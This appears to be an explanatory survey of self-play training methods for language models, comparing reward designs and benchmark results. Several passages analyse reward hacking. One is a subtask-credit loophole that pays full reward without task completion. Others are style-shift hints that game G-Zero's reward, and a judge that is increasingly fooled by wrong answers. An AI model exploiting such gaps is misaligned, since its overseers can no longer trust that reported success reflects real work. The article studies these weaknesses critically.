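A computer can often check the result of a long practical task, for instance whether an apple is now in the fridge. Writing the task is harder, because the writer has to know what is possible from the current state and how to test whether it has been done. Producing the data for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, took five months.

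Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, have the proposer carry out each task before setting it, as Alice did in the early work on asymmetric self-play. Each task goes through five steps:

1. The proposer explores the environment and declares a task.
2. It carries out the task. When it completes a meaningful part, it can name that part as a subtask, and the system saves the state of the environment.
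3. It writes a final description of the task, and the system saves the final state.
4. A filter discards the task if any subtasks are redundant, or if the description names an app or object that never came up while the proposer was acting.
5. The system resets the environment, and the solver attempts the task from the description alone.

The solver earns 1 if its final state matches the saved one. Otherwise, it earns the share of saved subtask states that it reached along the way. The proposer's reward for a valid task is

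1 − |2p − 1| + w₁ · K + w₂ · A

where p is the share of solver attempts that finish the task, K is the number of subtasks, A is the number of different kinds of action the proposer used, and w₁ and w₂ are weights.

Partial credit matters because a model learns nothing from a batch of attempts with identical scores. Suppose the solver finishes a task 5 percent of the time and makes eight attempts. If only finishing earns credit, all eight attempts get the same score 66 percent of the time, almost always because they all fail. Suppose instead that subtasks also earn credit, and that a failed attempt completes no subtasks half the time, one 30 percent of the time and two 20 percent of the time. Eight failed attempts then get identical scores only 0.4 percent of the time.

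The formula leaves a loophole. If the subtasks are picking up the apple and washing it, a solver that does both but never puts the apple in the fridge has reached every saved subtask state, so it earns 1, the same as for finishing the task. A proposer can avoid this by also naming the last step as a subtask, but the formula doesn't require this.

The reward for subtasks could also encourage padding. Liu and colleagues tested for this in AppWorld by tracing which of the proposer's actions contributed to the final result. The share of actions that contributed was higher with subtasks than without.

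The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and AppWorld. The model had 4 billion parameters in the first two and 30 billion in AppWorld. In Self-Challenging, an earlier method, a proposer that does not train writes both the tasks and the programs that check them.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
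| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

These scores come from the benchmarks' own tests, which were not used in the self-play training. If the solver had mainly learned to exploit the saved states, it would not have improved this much.

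In ScienceWorld, a version whose proposer wrote tasks without first acting in the environment scored 4.8 percent. Letting the proposer act first raised the score to 24.7 percent, and also naming subtasks raised it to 42.9 percent. Adding subtasks changes both the tasks and the solver's reward, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. In AppWorld, subtasks made little difference on simple tasks but a large difference on the most complex ones.

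Explorer-Zero relies on a simulator that people built and the system can reset. The saved state shows what the proposer did, but the proposer's description of the task could still be inaccurate, since the filter checks only the names of apps and objects. The method is also hard to use in the real world, where actions such as emailing a customer can't be undone and repeated. Liu and colleagues add that their checks measure whether a task was completed, not whether it was safe or appropriate.

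### Questions for a search engine

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to looking up facts. The proposer and the solver start from the same model, and both can search English Wikipedia. The proposer follows a chain of facts through several passages and writes a question with a short answer. It might ask in which country the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. The solver has to find the architect's name and then the country of birth, and it receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the proposer's.

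If k of the solver's n attempts match, the proposer earns

(n − k) / (n − 1)

or 0 if all of the attempts match or none do, plus a small reward for correct formatting. With five attempts, a question that the solver gets right once earns 1, and a question it gets right four times earns 0.25.

Every attempt involves several searches, so training the proposer takes a lot of compute. The usual method compares several questions written from the same prompt, which takes 20 model runs per prompt. Yue and colleagues generate one question per prompt and compare it with other questions that need the same number of steps, which takes only six runs.

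Dr. Zero tested its solver on seven sets of questions, counting an answer as right only if it exactly matched the known answer. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 32.6 percent. Search-R1, which trains on human-written questions and answers, averaged 32.7 percent, and a version of R-Zero with search averaged 25.6 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Dr. Zero scored 37.2 percent and Search-R1 scored 38.4 percent.

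The smaller Dr. Zero and Search-R1 models nearly tied overall. Dr. Zero did better on questions that need one fact, averaging 46.7 percent to Search-R1's 40.8, but worse on questions that combine several facts, averaging 22.0 percent to 26.6. Self-play taught the model to look up facts but was less successful at teaching it to combine them.

Improvement also stopped early. The larger model scored 36.6 after one round, 37.2 after two and 36.0 after three.

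The check used in training is weaker than Explorer-Zero's, because no program confirms that the proposer's answer is true. The proposer is prompted to support every step with a passage, and a question earns a difficulty reward only if at least one solver attempt agrees with the proposer's answer. But the solver may misread a passage the same way the proposer did. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards reduce wrong or ambiguous answers without eliminating them. The final tests use known answers, so the reported gains do not depend on the proposer being right.

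### Documents the solver cannot see

In Dr. Zero, both roles can search the same encyclopedia. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPICE* that the proposer should know something the solver does not. They write that if both roles know the same things, the model's factual errors build up as it trains on them, and the proposer runs out of real challenges and falls back on simpler, more repetitive questions.

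The argument is strongest for factual questions. A proposer can still set hard problems for a solver with the same knowledge, for example by multiplying two large prime numbers and requesting the factors. Similarly, the Absolute Zero Reasoner runs a program and has the solver find an input that gives the same output. But no similar method lets a model check whether its beliefs about history are true.

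SPICE takes its material from 20,000 web documents. One model plays both roles:

1. As proposer, it reads a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from the passage. The question is either multiple-choice or has a short answer, such as a number or an expression.
2. As solver, the same model answers the question eight times without seeing the passage.
3. A program compares each answer with the one the proposer gave. The solver earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

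If a share p of the attempts match, the proposer earns

exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The reward is 1 when half the attempts match, 0.37 when one in eight matches, and 0.04 when all or none match. A badly formed question gets −0.1.

Questions become more demanding as training goes on. One passage gives the sizes of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At step 50, the proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon. By step 480, it described a planet whose moon is the size of ours and orbits at 374,000 km, and whose star is the size of the Sun. It asked how far away the star must be for the moon to cover it exactly. The two must look equally large from the planet, so the distance is 374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475, or about 149.7 million km. The closest answer option was 149.6 million km.

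This example also shows the limits of a document as a check. The passage contains the number 149.6 million but not the question about the alien planet, so the model had to work out for itself that the number answers the question. A solver could also recognise the distance from the Earth to the Sun among the four options and choose it without doing any geometry.

SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over 11 benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9 percent, while R-Zero raised it to 39.5 and Absolute Zero to 40.7. With Qwen3-8B-Base, SPICE raised the average from 43.0 to 48.7, and the other two methods reached about 46. The benchmarks have known answers, and GPT-4o decided only whether two differently written answers meant the same thing, which leaves much less room for error than judging quality.

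The documents explain only part of the gain. With the smaller model, SPICE reached 43.9 percent when trained with documents and 40.7 percent without them, so training without outside text produced about 60 percent of the improvement. Keeping the documents but switching to Absolute Zero's reward for the proposer also lowered the score to 40.7 percent. The choice of reward therefore seems to matter about as much as access to documents.

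The choice of documents affects what the model learns. Training on mathematical documents alone gave the best mathematics average, 53.4 percent, but only 29.8 percent in general reasoning. General documents gave 44.4 percent in mathematics and 37.0 percent in general reasoning. Liu and colleagues write that their question formats allow self-play in any language domain. This seems too strong, because one can take a fact or a figure from a document but can't use the document to settle which of two condolence letters is kinder.

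### Keeping the proposer close to human questions

Outside material can also keep a proposer's questions varied. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. Without any examples, the estimate was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5. It was 29.1 for a proposer that drew examples from a whole collection of 175 human-written tasks, compared with 20.0 for the collection itself. Varied requests may still be poor material for a model to practice on, though.

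*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to R-Zero in a method called R-Few. The proposer sees zero to five randomly chosen human examples before writing a question. The solver attempts both human and invented questions, and the system ranks them by solve rate and trains on those in the middle. Votes still supply the answers to the invented questions.

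The human examples are 1 or 5 percent of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web, so "few" means about 2,300 or 11,600. General-Reasoner trained on the whole collection. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks with known answers.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1 percent | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5 percent | 50.7 | 56.7 |
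| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few did slightly better than training on 20 times as many human questions. But its solver also trains directly on the human questions, and the experiments do not include a solver trained on those questions alone. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain over R-Zero comes from better invented questions.

The questions are better evidence that human examples keep the proposer stable. In R-Zero, a measure of how much the questions' wording varied fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It then recovered, mainly because the questions had become much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. R-Few's questions stayed about the same length and kept their variety while getting harder.

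### A reward made from hints

SPICE and R-Few still need answers short enough to compare. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement and uses neither a verifier nor a judge. The proposer writes a request and a hint, and the reward depends on how much the hint changes the probability the solver assigns to its own answer.

Suppose the request is for a letter of condolence and the hint is to mention a particular memory of the person who died. The solver first writes a letter, a, without the hint. The system then calculates how likely each word of that letter was without the hint and how likely it would have been with it:

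δ = average over the words of a of [ log π(word | request) − log π(word | request, hint) ]

(Strictly, the average is over tokens, which can be parts of words.) If the hint lowers the probability of every word from 0.50 to 0.45, δ is about 0.11. A large δ means the model would write something quite different with the hint. In principle, this happens only if the request was difficult and the hint contained something the model had missed.

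The proposer trains to raise δ. The solver then writes a second letter with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer that letter to the first, so it learns to write the better letter without the hint.

The weakness is that δ measures change rather than improvement. A hint to write the letter as a limerick would also make the original words much less likely, and the solver would train to prefer the limerick. The paper includes a theorem that the method comes close to the best possible policy, but only if the answers written with hints are better most of the time.

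Huang and colleagues added several defences. The proposer loses reward for repeating questions and for hints longer than about 200 characters. A 500-character hint lowers the reward by 0.09, which is more than the average δ of about 0.05 in the data they kept. Filters remove answers that are repetitive, copy the request or are much longer than the original. The system also discards the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because a very effective hint may give the answer away. This probably removes the limerick, but the proposer is then trained to produce the kind of pair that the solver never trains on. This last filter had little effect on the average score, which was 35.0 with it and 34.7 without.

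The table shows results after two rounds on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, AIME's competition problems and IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a model followed precise instructions.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval | IFEval | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.9 | 52.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| With G-Zero | 8.5 | 54.0 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1 | 67.2 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
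| With G-Zero | 27.9 | 68.0 | 6.8 | 0.6 |

More than 70 percent of the training pairs in the first Qwen round came from open-ended tasks, yet the resulting model improved most in mathematics and got slightly worse at open-ended requests. The Llama model did improve on open-ended requests, but another model judged those answers. So most of the independently confirmed gains are in the checkable domains that the method was meant to move beyond.

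### A judge that learns from how answers were made

*J-Zero* returns to a learned judge but keeps training it. Chu and colleagues train it partly on answers that the models assemble from subtasks. Given a request for a week in Paris with two children, for example, the challenger splits it into transport, hotels, activities, restaurants and layout. The solver handles each part, and the challenger combines the results into a plan that the judge is trained to prefer.

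In each round, the challenger trains for five steps to write requests on which the solver scores badly. It loses reward for repetition, and its prompt asks that only about one in six requests be a mathematics or logic problem. The solver then trains for 15 steps on the requests where its answers' scores vary most, and the judge trains for eight steps on new pairs.

The average score on three open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 20.8 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 13.2 to 23.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base. On tasks with checkable answers, the average rose from 44.9 to 54.4 for the 4B model and from 50.7 to 58.6 for the 8B model. The gains on checkable tasks give some independent support for the method, but other models judged all the open-ended answers.

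With a frozen judge, the smaller model still achieved about 60 percent of its open-ended gain. That judge had already been trained on many preferences, while the Qwen models had not been trained as assistants, so self-play may have been transferring what the judge had already learned about the answers people like. A test with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fits this explanation. That model had already been trained as an assistant, and its open-ended average rose only from 17.0 to 17.3.

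The judge itself improved on RM-Bench, a test outside the training loop. Its accuracy rose from 85.1 to 89.9 percent on pairs where the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one, and fell by less than a point on pairs where the better answer is more elaborate. Style apparently had less influence on its judgments after training. This is encouraging, but the solver never trained against those pairs, and accuracy on a fixed test has been a poor guide to whether a judge stays reliable when a solver trains against it.

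Rubrics could also make a judge more robust, and they helped every judge that Yu and colleagues tested. In a method called POP, the model writes a rubric along with each task. Chu and colleagues group POP with SPICE as methods that find new tasks in existing text. A rubric makes the criteria explicit, but the judge is likely to miss anything the model overlooked when writing it.

### When another model keeps the score

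Two of these studies report conflicting results for R-Zero and G-Zero. Both tested the methods on Qwen3-8B-Base using AlpacaEval, corrected for length and compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Training | Win rate in *G-Zero*, percent | Win rate in *J-Zero*, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 12.9 |
| R-Zero | 8.0 | 18.4 |
| G-Zero | 8.5 | 18.4 |

Huang and colleagues found that both methods made the model slightly worse, while Chu and colleagues found that both improved it by more than five points. The studies used different judges from the Qwen family, but this may not explain the whole difference, because they also trained their models separately and Chu and colleagues reported each method's best round. Still, a gain of a few points on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a method works.

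J-Zero raised the same model's win rate to 33.5 percent, a gain too large to dismiss this way. But on a set of creative writing tasks, the model's win rate against a stronger opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rose only from 1.7 to 3.9 percent.

None of these open-ended results includes blind comparisons by people. G-Zero and J-Zero relied instead on judges much like the models used in training.

### Is an imperfect check enough?

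Bailey and colleagues suggest that people learn with only imperfect verification. A writer improves by noticing which pages bore readers, although readers are often wrong about why. In self-play, R-Zero's solver kept improving when only about two-thirds of its labels were right, and a model that practised poker got better at mathematics. A model may not need an exact check for every task if the errors are scattered and some of what it learns carries over to other tasks.

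The opposing argument is that a model trained against a weak check will learn to exploit whatever the check misses. In the audit with hidden answers, the judge accepted more and more wrong answers while accuracy stayed flat. G-Zero has no judge, but it still needed rules against long hints, repeated questions and copied text, and those rules covered only the tricks its designers had thought of.

The comparison with people supports self-play less than it appears to. A writer has many readers, who disagree with one another and do not all share one blind spot. A policy, by contrast, makes many thousands of attempts against the same judge, so it has far more chances to find an error in the judge that it can exploit every time. Imperfect checks seem most promising when they use information that the policy cannot influence, such as the state of a simulator or the text of a document. That information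 is much easier to get for facts and actions than for taste or judgement.

Researchers at AI companies have written much of this work, and they are cautious about how far it has come. In the July 2026 version of *Dr. Zero*, Yue and colleagues, several of them at Meta, say they plan to protect the process against reward hacking and the amplification of bias, and to overcome the early plateaus. The Tencent researchers who developed R-Few list open-ended domains as future work. *J-Zero*, which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, tests models of up to 8 billion parameters, but not larger models or those that reason at length. Experiments on small open models are little evidence of how these companies train their products, but they show that the companies are investigating self-play well beyond mathematics and code.
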